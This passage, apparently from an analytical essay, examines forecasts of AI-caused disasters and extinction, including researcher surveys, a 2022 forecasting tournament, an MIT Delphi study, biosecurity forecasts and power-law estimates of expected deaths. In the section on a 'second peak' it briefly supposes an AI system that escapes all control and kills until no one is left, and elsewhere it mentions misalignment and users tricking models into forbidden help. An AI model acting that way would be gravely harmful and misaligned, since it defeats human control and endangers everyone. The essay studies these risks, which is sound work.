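When more than four-fifths of invitees don't reply, those who do might be unusually worried. The Harvard study gives an idea of how far self-selection could distort the result. It asked the audience at a public event on AI existential risk a slightly altered version of the general question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. The study also lists the altered wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys as possible reasons for the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are clearly not typical.

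AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Grace and colleagues then used public information to compare 369 of the 2023 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Most such characteristics had no clear connection with people's views on high-level machine intelligence. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners can't have made up most of the sample.

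This evidence is decent but not conclusive. Public records show where people work, not how worried they are. The invitations linked to earlier rounds, so recipients who followed the links could learn that the survey asked about extinction. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, and if they were even modestly overrepresented, the average would rise.

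The bias might also run in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that these surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The newest round probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. It is unclear whether those researchers would have given higher or lower estimates.

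One participant in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, argues that non-response distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts the numbers themselves. That seems right, and it makes the ranking of the eleven scenarios more trustworthy than the 5% or 10% figures, but estimating expected harm requires the actual probabilities.

### Skipped questions and small numbers

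AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, in response to the suspicion that the extinction figures come from a small group who chose to answer. The 2023 numbers support this: the three direct versions received 2,637 answers between them, and 2,650 people finished the survey. Nobody could skip the broad question and continue. The suspicion is more plausible for 2022, when only 149 and 162 people answered the two direct versions then in use.

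It is harder to know what a respondent means by 5%. Someone who has barely considered the question and wants to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" might write 1%, 5% or 10%, and the choice changes the expected harm by up to a factor of ten. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the questions. Grace and colleagues themselves cite research behind the 2022 tournament in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of other rare events.

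The defence is that AI researchers know the subject and are used to working with numbers, so examples might sway them less. Grace and colleagues add that if unfamiliarity with small probabilities inflated the answers, people who had thought more about AI risk should have given lower numbers, but they gave higher ones. This second argument is only partly convincing, because people who already believe AI is dangerous have a reason to think about it more. Their high estimates may have led to the extra thought, rather than the other way around.

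The wording of a question can affect AI researchers' answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do so for every occupation. Although the two events are nearly the same, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, and nobody knows quite why. By comparison, the three direct questions about extinction got very similar answers. But all three used the same phrase for the outcome, which covered more than extinction, so their agreement doesn't show how researchers would respond to a question about extinction alone.

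### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about their concerns. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This seems to conflict with a survey in which half the respondents gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

The two results are compatible, because a person's main worry need not be the worst thing they consider possible. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and be nearly certain that AI will flood the next election with fake videos. She may well name the videos as her main concern, because they are happening now and she might be able to do something about them. People also answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, while AI Impacts asks them directly for the probability of extinction.

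A small poll suggests that the same people hold both views. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most saw the major risks in how people use AI and in the social effects of its spread. Yet 30% thought it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

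A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than a researcher could plausibly attribute to fake videos, so anyone ranking concerns by expected deaths would put extinction first. Perhaps most researchers don't rank their concerns that way, or aren't confident enough in the 5% to act on it. They may also have been thinking mostly of disempowerment, which could involve far fewer expected deaths.

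## How likely are AI disasters that kill far fewer people?

The forecasts so far either cover only disasters that kill roughly 800 million people or more, or set no minimum size. For smaller disasters, the clearest numbers come from the 2026 expert panel, which also considered major harm events, defined as those that kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause one by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%.

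Superforecasters were less worried than experts about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but more worried about major harm events. So they do expect AI to cause serious damage, and their figures for catastrophe are low because they expect that damage to stop far short of 800 million deaths.

Both groups thought that a major harm event, if one happens at all, has an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the overall probabilities gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031 for experts, and 35% and 18% for superforecasters. These results are approximate because they are calculated from medians.

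### What counts as a major harm event

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Few of these causes require an AI system with its own goals, so forecasters could again disagree about how much of the harm to attribute to AI.

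Financial losses alone can meet the threshold, so the 62% is not the chance of a deadly AI disaster. Converting it into expected deaths requires guessing how many of the events would be purely financial.

The two halves of the threshold also differ greatly in severity. Equating 50 deaths with $100 billion values each life at $2 billion. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on AI-assisted biological attacks, treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, 50 deaths come to about $400 million. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and the panel's median expert expected $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. A single $100 billion attack would exceed even that forecast for a full year. Cyberattacks can do plenty of damage that nobody reports to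 the FBI, but most of the 62% probably comes from the 50-death half of the threshold.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study of expert judgements, set a much higher threshold for deaths, and its estimates were still alarming. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

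The 24 risks range from biased decisions and toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The table shows three of the ten kinds of harm on MIT FutureTech's published scale.

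| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
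| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

A loss of $50 billion fits none of the levels. The researchers originally started the top level at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level by 2030 if organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual"). They also considered a world with cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks ("pragmatic mitigations"). The table shows the mean probability of catastrophic harm for some of the risks they rated highest, and for false information, which had one of the five highest average severity scores.

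| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | – |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident, or a system acting against its makers' wishes. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. The 95% confidence intervals for the top two overlap, at 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, so their order isn't meaningful.

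Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but no risk fell below a 5% chance of catastrophe. The first three risks in the table stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The comparison provides little evidence about which measures would work, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short and concede that different experts may have imagined different policies. The biggest reductions were in the risks that started highest, perhaps only because those had further to fall.

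### A familiar risk and an extreme one

One expert on AI discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm, leaving no points for milder outcomes or catastrophe. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the same expert put 60 points on substantial harm and 20 on severe. By contrast, some experts thought misalignment was unlikely but would be "rapidly catastrophic" if it happened, while others thought it implausible with current AI designs.

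The panel's averages show a milder form of this contrast. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the researchers turned each set of points into one score, by multiplying each level's number by its probability:

$$S = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$$

False information scored 3.44 and dangerous capabilities 3.49, which looks like a tie. But the probability of the top level is 12.8% for the first and 21.5% for the second. One can remove the top level from each score and find the average level of everything else:

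$$\frac{3.44 - 5(0.128)}{1 - 0.128} \approx 3.21 \qquad \frac{3.49 - 5(0.215)}{1 - 0.215} \approx 3.08$$

Leaving catastrophe aside, experts expected false information to do slightly more damage than dangerous capabilities. An average above 3 requires some points on level 4, severe harm, so the panel must have put at least 18 points there for false information but could have put as few as 6 there for dangerous capabilities. Compared with dangerous capabilities, false information has more of its points in the upper middle of the scale and fewer at the top.

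The score hides this difference because every step counts equally. Moving a point from negligible to minor raises the score as much as moving one from severe to catastrophic, although the first step adds some injuries and the second could add billions of deaths. The scores are a reasonable way to rank 24 worries, but they can't be used to calculate expected harm.

### Why the Delphi figures are so high

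The Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities alone is about 60 times the 0.35% chance that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave an AI catastrophe by 2030, and about 2,000 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. Saeri and colleagues point to the thresholds to explain the gap, which were a million deaths in the Delphi study and 800 million in the tournament.

That can't be the whole explanation. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave answers that imply about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031, and an event needed only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion cost to count. Any single event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion is also a major harm event, so it can't be more likely than a major harm event. Yet the Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from just one of 24 risks at 21.5%, with a slightly earlier deadline.

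An outcome can qualify for the top Delphi level on several grounds other than deaths or money. Examples are a total surveillance state, the global abolition of rights, and a general breakdown of truth and trust. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

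Experts could also add up many small losses. One expert, writing about false information, noted that scams already cost Australia around $10 billion a year, and doubted that any amount of money could keep losses from AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. Adding up losses is sensible when the question is about a risk's harm over five years. But it means that losses of $20 billion a year count as a catastrophe by 2030, even if nothing happens that most people would call a disaster. The 2026 panel's question, by contrast, was about a single event.

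It is also unclear which harms to attribute to AI. An expert on the loss of shared reality included the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements over COVID, and argued that the scale might need a level above catastrophic. Another asked whether harm meant all the damage done by AI decisions or only the damage beyond what would have happened without AI. They gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative were a blood test that those patients couldn't afford, the formula's true harm might be smaller or larger than the deaths associated with it.

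The choice of experts matters too. The Delphi participants specialise in AI risk but had no measured forecasting record. Some nominated themselves, and each rated the fields they had chosen to work in. The 21.5% is also a mean, whereas the tournament figures are medians. Saeri and colleagues report sharp disagreement about how much probability to assign to the top level, so a few very high answers may have raised the mean, as they did among AI researchers in 2023.

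Saeri and colleagues defend their figures by saying they are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This test is lenient, because a platform estimate of 2% would count as agreeing with a Delphi figure of 20%.

### Why the 24 probabilities don't add up

Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance each would sum to at least 180%, which can't be a probability. If the 18 were independent, the chance that at least one of them reached the top level would be

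$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

or more. If the smaller risks only ever reached it together with the largest, the chance would be just 21.5%. The experts never estimated this combined probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high one, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

The categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mostly causes of harm that would appear under another heading. If a rushed, badly regulated AI system helped a terrorist start a pandemic in 2029, the same deaths could count under four of the 24 risks.

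### Epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people

Forecasts of human-caused epidemics avoid much of this confusion, because they concern one kind of event and a definite number of deaths. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

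Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a risk closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

They also thought safeguards could remove most of the increase. The median expert's estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from tricking models into giving forbidden help and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders.

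A laboratory trial later gave a reason to doubt the higher figure. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models, a difference that chance could explain. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results, and the median predictions were 12% without the models and 27% with them.

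The same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates and 30 left them unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change given how much they had overestimated the models' usefulness. Some of the remaining risk is unrelated to AI, since the question included accidental laboratory leaks.

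The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with language models and 5% without them, their median estimate would be 0.7%. For now, the two results are compatible, because a model can answer a virologist's questions very well without making a beginner competent in the lab.

These are annual risks, so they accumulate. If they stayed constant, 0.3% a year would become about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% would become about 14%. Over five years, the higher figure comes to about 7%, a third of the Delphi estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, even though the epidemic threshold is only 100,000 deaths. The Delphi category, however, includes many other attacks.

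*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* goes a step further and converts a similar forecast into expected deaths. It supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives the average size of the epidemics behind the estimate:

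$$\frac{12{,}000}{0.010 - 0.0015} \approx 1.4 \text{ million deaths}$$

That is 14 times the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, so the average matters as much as the probability. Neither is well known. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. Two forecasters at opposite ends of that range would differ by a factor of 200 in the deaths they expected, even if they agreed on the size of an epidemic.

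## What shape of harm distribution do the forecasts imply?

Forecasts for small and large AI disasters are points on one curve, which gives the probability that deaths exceed any given number. If the curve falls steeply, most expected deaths come from survivable disasters. If it falls slowly, extinction can account for most expected deaths despite being the least likely outcome. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts give the curve's slope at the highest death tolls.

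### How often an AI catastrophe would end in extinction

For 2100, the tournament medians give these conditional extinction probabilities:

$$\text{AI experts: } \frac{3\%}{12\%} = 25\% \qquad \text{Superforecasters: } \frac{0.38\%}{2.13\%} \approx 18\%$$

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the probability they gave for extinction if a catastrophe occurs was only 1.4 times as high. Most of the disagreement about extinction is therefore about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. Both groups' figures imply that such a catastrophe would have between a one-in-six and a one-in-four chance of killing everyone.

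The agreement doesn't extend to earlier dates. For 2050, the medians Hadshar reports give 22% for the experts and only 4% for the superforecasters. Subtracting the 2050 medians from the 2100 medians gives rough figures for the second half of the century:

$$\text{AI experts: } \frac{3 - 1.1}{12 - 5} \approx 27\% \qquad \text{Superforecasters: } \frac{0.38 - 0.03}{2.13 - 0.73} = 25\%$$

Superforecasters seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe before 2050 would rarely kill everyone, but that a later one would do so about as often as the experts expected. That would make sense if they pictured early disasters as misuse of limited systems and later ones as caused by far more capable AI, but we can't tell from the medians whether they reasoned this way.

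The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower ratios. For 2100, their medians imply ratios of about 5% for superforecasters and 8% for AI experts, though these groups had only 16 and five members. Some estimates from outside the tournament imply higher ratios. Hadshar lists figures from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who gave roughly a 14% chance by 2070 that AI systems would seek power in ways that do great damage, for example over $1 trillion, and a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. That ratio is 36%, even though his threshold for disaster is much lower than the tournament's 800 million deaths. But his definition of existential catastrophe also includes some futures in which people survive without power.

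A further problem is that a ratio of medians isn't the median ratio. Consider three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 0.6% | 5% |
| B | 4% | 3% | 75% |
| C | 40% | 36% | 90% |

The three people's median forecasts are 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, the same as the experts' figures, so the ratio of the medians is 25%. But the median of the three individual ratios is 75%, and none of them is close to 25%.

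The two methods can also give the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute took the median of its 2026 experts' individual ratios and found that the experts attributed two-thirds of catastrophic risk to AI under rapid progress. Dividing the two medians, 10% by 15%, also gives two-thirds. This is mildly reassuring, but the 2022 forecasts involve a different ratio and different people. The institute has the data to settle the matter by calculating each 2022 forecaster's own ratio of extinction to catastrophe.

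### From two probabilities to a power law

A power law is the simplest curve that allows for rare, enormous events. It has the form

$$P(D \ge x) = C x^{-a}$$

where $D$ is the number of deaths in the worst AI event, $C$ sets the overall level of risk, and $a$ is the tail exponent, which determines how fast the probability falls as $x$ grows. Whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, the probability shrinks by a factor of $10^a$.

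The step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion is exactly tenfold, so the exponent follows directly from the two medians:

$$a = \log_{10} \frac{P(\text{catastrophe})}{P(\text{extinction})}$$

For AI experts, this is $\log_{10}(12/3) \approx 0.60$. For superforecasters it is $\log_{10}(2.13/0.38) \approx 0.75$.

Both exponents are below 1, so larger events contribute more to expected deaths than smaller ones. If size goes up by a factor of 10 and probability goes down by a factor of $10^a$, their product changes by a factor of $10^{1-a}$. Each tenfold increase in size therefore multiplies the contribution to expected deaths by 2.5 with the experts' exponent and by 1.8 with the superforecasters'. With an exponent of exactly 1, events that kill 1 million to 10 million people would contribute as much as those that kill 10 million to 100 million. With an exponent of 2, each tenfold increase in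 size would reduce the contribution to a tenth.

If the human population had no limit, an exponent below 1 would make expected deaths infinite. But nothing can kill more than about 8 billion people, so expected deaths are finite, and all the probability that the formula would assign to larger death tolls becomes probability of extinction.

### Expected deaths, step by step

Expected deaths from extinction can be calculated without fitting a curve, by multiplying the probability of extinction by 8 billion deaths. The AI experts' 3% probability gives 240 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 30 million.

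For catastrophes with survivors, the experts' medians leave a probability of 12% minus 3%, or 9%. Each such event kills at least 800 million people, so expected deaths are at least 72 million whatever the shape of the curve. To get a central estimate, one can add up size times probability along the power law, from a lower limit $L$ of 0.8 billion to an upper limit $U$ of 8 billion:

$$E = P(\text{catastrophe}) \times L \times \frac{a}{1-a}\left[\left(\frac{U}{L}\right)^{1-a} - 1\right]$$

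For the experts, the product of the first two terms is 96 million, the fraction is about 1.51 and the bracket is 1.5, so $E$ is about 218 million. For the superforecasters, the values are 17 million, 2.98 and 0.78, so $E$ is about 40 million. Dividing $E$ by the probability of a catastrophe with survivors gives an average of 2.4 billion deaths per event for the experts and 2.3 billion for the superforecasters.

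On these figures, extinction accounts for 52% of the experts' expected deaths from AI catastrophe and 43% of the superforecasters', even without counting future people. The next table shows how much those shares change if the average survivable catastrophe is smaller or larger than the power law implies.

| Average deaths in a catastrophe with survivors | Experts: expected deaths with survivors | Experts: extinction's share | Superforecasters: expected deaths with survivors | Superforecasters: extinction's share |
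|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion (the minimum) | 72 million | 77% | 14 million | 68% |
| 2.4 or 2.3 billion (power law) | 218 million | 52% | 40 million | 43% |
| 4.4 billion (all sizes equally likely) | 396 million | 38% | 77 million | 28% |
| Almost 8 billion (the maximum) | 720 million | 25% | 140 million | 18% |

Extinction's share of expected deaths is at least the probability that a catastrophe causes extinction, because a survivable catastrophe can't kill more people than extinction does. Under the experts' forecasts, extinction accounts for most expected deaths if the average survivable catastrophe kills fewer than about 2.7 billion people. For superforecasters, the limit is about 1.7 billion.

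Choosing different forecasts changes the result as much as choosing a different curve. The superforecasters' medians for 2050 give an exponent of 1.39, above the dividing line, and extinction's share drops to about 16%. The most accurate predictors among the superforecasters give an exponent of 1.32 for 2100 and a share of about 18%. The experts' 2050 medians still give a share of 49%. "Roughly half" is therefore a fair summary of both full groups' forecasts for the century, but not of the superforecasters' forecasts for 2050.

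### AI compared with nuclear war and disease

The same calculation works for the other dangers in the tournament. The figures below come from superforecasters' medians for 2100, with expected deaths calculated assuming a power law.

| Cause | Conditional extinction probability | Tail exponent | Expected deaths, with survivors | Expected deaths, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 0.75 | 40 million | 30 million |
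| Natural disasters other than disease | 9% | 1.07 | 0.9 million | 0.3 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9% | 1.73 | 62 million | 6 million |
| Disease | 0.7% | 2.18 | 25 million | 1 million |

AI is the only cause with an exponent below 1. Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one, but expected deaths are nearly the same, at about 68 million for nuclear and 70 million for AI, because an AI catastrophe would be about ten times as likely to kill everyone. On these medians, a person who cares only about the number of people killed would have no reason to rank nuclear war above AI.

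Extinction accounts for only about 4% of expected deaths from disease. If the same were true of AI, a planner trying to prevent deaths could focus on survivable disasters and give extinction little attention.

However, the steep curve for disease reflects only the superforecasters' forecasts. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the yearly danger from future biotechnology. He found that the specialists' forecasts imply about 20 times as much yearly mortality as the superforecasters' do, but 140 times as much yearly extinction risk. So the two groups disagreed about the shape of the biological risk as well as its size, with specialists assigning a far larger share of it to extinction. There were only 14 biosecurity specialists, so the factor of 140 is shaky. Still, it makes the near-agreement between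 specialists and superforecasters on AI's conditional probability more interesting, because the same two kinds of forecaster didn't agree as closely on biology.

### Small disasters are frequent but contribute few deaths

The 2026 expert panel adds a point much lower on the curve. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event and a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The difference is a 60% chance that AI does major harm by 2050 without causing a catastrophe. About 97% of the risk, measured by frequency, therefore lies in disasters below the 10% line.

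Expected deaths look very different, with the 2% chance of catastrophe contributing at least 16 million. If the 2022 experts' forecasts for 2050 are a guide, the average catastrophe, counting cases of extinction, would kill about 3.6 billion people, which raises the contribution to 72 million. Smaller disasters would have to kill 27 million people on average to match even the 16 million. That average is hard to reconcile with the cyberattacks and infrastructure failures that forecasters most often had in mind.

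Fitting a power law through the two 2026 points gives a more specific estimate. From 50 deaths to 800 million, the death toll grows by a factor of 16 million while the probability falls by a factor of only 31, so the exponent is about 0.21. Adding up death toll times probability over that range gives about 4 million expected deaths. The previous section's estimate for AI-assisted bioterrorism, 12,000 extra deaths a year, would add up to about 290,000 by 2050.

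The 4 million could be too low, because the true curve may lie above a line drawn between two distant points. As a very pessimistic case, suppose the curve extends from 800 million deaths toward smaller death tolls, with the 2022 experts' exponent of 0.60, until the probability reaches 62%. That happens at 2.7 million deaths, so every major harm event would kill at least that many people. Even then, disasters below the 10% line would contribute about 22 million expected deaths, still well short of 72 million.

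Some of the 62% covers events that cause only financial damage, and excluding them would lower these totals. The 62% is also the chance of *at least one* event, and there could be many. But a thousand events with a thousand deaths each would add only one million deaths.

Small disasters still matter. They are far more likely than catastrophes, and a government could reasonably spend heavily on preventing them if prevention is cheap. But they can't account for much of the expected death toll unless the chance of catastrophe is far lower than the panel believed.

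### The curve bends

Two points can't confirm a power law, because some power law passes through any two falling points. Additional points can test it, and a single power law doesn't fit them. The exponent is about 0.21 between a major harm event and a catastrophe, using the 2026 medians, but 0.60 between a catastrophe and extinction, using the 2022 medians. The comparison is loose because the medians come from different panels with different deadlines, but the difference is large.

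A more basic problem is that both curves give impossible probabilities for smaller disasters. With an exponent of 0.60, the experts' curve makes an AI disaster that kills about 24 million people certain by 2100, and gives anything smaller a probability above 100%. The superforecasters' curve reaches 100% at about 5 million deaths. The real curve must flatten somewhere above those sizes.

Disease shows the same bend within a single tournament. Clancy reports a 2022 question about engineered pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity, to which superforecasters gave a 4% chance by 2100. They gave 0.8% for more than 10% of humanity and 0.01% for extinction. The first tenfold step in deaths cuts the probability by a factor of five, and the second cuts it by a factor of 80. In exponents, that is a move from 0.7 to 1.9. (Teams debated the 1% question during the tournament, while the other two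 came from the survey afterwards, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a change.)

Harford suggests that small AI losses, which people can observe, may reveal something about the larger risks. They may, but simple extrapolation gives higher chances of extinction than the forecasters did. Extending the gentle 0.21 slope by one more tenfold step would imply that about 60% of AI catastrophes end in extinction, more than double the experts' figure. The error is far larger for engineered disease, where continuing the slope from the first step would put the chance of extinction at 0.16%, or 16 times the superforecasters' estimate.

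More forecasts in the middle of the range would help. For war, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) worked in stages, starting with the chance of a war between the United States and China or between Russia and NATO, then estimating a chance of about 50% that such a war would kill at least 10 million people. A similar chain of questions about AI, at one million, ten million, 100 million and four billion deaths, would show where the probability starts to fall faster or slower as the death toll rises. The AI-model forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute come closest because they cover several levels of severity, but an incident can also reach a level through economic damage, with $220 billion treated as equivalent to 100,000 deaths.

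### What the record of wars suggests

Wars are the best-known case of human-caused harm that follows a power law, and unlike AI forecasts, the data on them come from a long list of actual events. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analysed the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law with a tail exponent of about 0.53 fits the wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths well. In such a distribution, most deaths come from a few enormous wars, and the two world wars do dominate the total.

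Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), examined about two thousand years of conflicts and also found an extremely heavy tail. Because a war can't kill more people than exist, they converted the bounded death tolls to an unbounded scale, fitted the tail there, and converted back. Their estimate of the average size of large conflicts was considerably higher than the average in the historical record, because a heavy-tailed process does most of its damage in events so rare that a record of ordinary length probably won't contain the worst of them. By the same reasoning, if AI harm has a tail exponent below 1, a modest death toll in AI's first decades is weak evidence that the long-run average will be modest.

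Clauset's exponent for wars, 0.53, is close to the AI experts' 0.60 but doesn't confirm it, because the war data cover a much lower range of deaths. The deadliest war in his data killed roughly 17 million people in battle, about a fiftieth of the number needed for a global catastrophe. If his exponent held for larger wars, a war that killed 800 million people would have about a 30% chance of killing all 8 billion. Superforecasters put the corresponding figure for nuclear war at about 2%. They evidently expected something to stop even the worst wars short of extinction. Clauset's data don't rule out such a barrier, and the superforecasters expected a much weaker one for AI.

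### A gap or a second peak

AI disasters may fall into two groups by size instead of following a smooth curve, even one that bends. A war or an epidemic, by contrast, can stop at almost any size, depending on when the fighting ends or how fast the disease spreads. If people can still switch an AI system off, they may do so after it has killed thousands or millions, but a system that has escaped all control and has reason to kill may continue until nobody is left. The distribution would then have one peak at smaller death tolls, another at extinction, and few events in between.

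Hadshar lists figures from an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in which the chance that superintelligent AI kills a billion people by 2100 is 5% and the chance that it causes extinction is also 5%. Taken literally, these figures imply that any such disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The figures could also match because respondents favored round numbers, so the survey is only weak evidence.

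If there is a gap between the largest survivable catastrophes and extinction, the power law overestimates how many catastrophes kill several billion people and leave survivors. If most survivable AI catastrophes are essentially AI-assisted epidemics, and follow the steep curve that superforecasters gave for disease, they would kill about 1.4 billion people on average. With the tournament's probabilities for AI catastrophe and extinction unchanged, extinction's share of expected deaths then rises to about 66% using the experts' forecasts and 56% using the superforecasters'.

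The second peak could also lie just short of extinction. Several tournament teams argued that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. If they are right, some of the events that forecasters counted as extinction would leave a few million survivors. If such events made up half of the experts' 3% probability of extinction, total expected deaths would barely change, because almost 8 billion people would still die in each event. But 120 million expected deaths would move from extinction to disasters with survivors, and extinction's share would fall from 52% to 26%.

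## How far can forecasts of such rare events be trusted?

Every expected-death figure so far depends on probabilities such as 0.38% and 3%, and nothing that happens by 2100 could show which is right. Human survival would be consistent with both and wouldn't greatly surprise someone who had said 50%, while extinction would leave no one to check the forecasts. Before the 2022 tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

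### Scores and past frequencies

Forecasters normally earn trust through their scores on many questions, but scores barely differ between one small probability and another. Under the common logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives probability $p$ to something that doesn't happen loses $-\ln(1-p)$ points, which is 0.001 points for a forecast of 0.1% and 0.00001 for one of 0.001%. Forecasting 51% instead of 50% for an election upset that doesn't happen adds 0.02 points to the loss, about twenty times the difference between those two forecasts. Someone who overestimates rare disasters a hundredfold can easily make up the loss on other questions.

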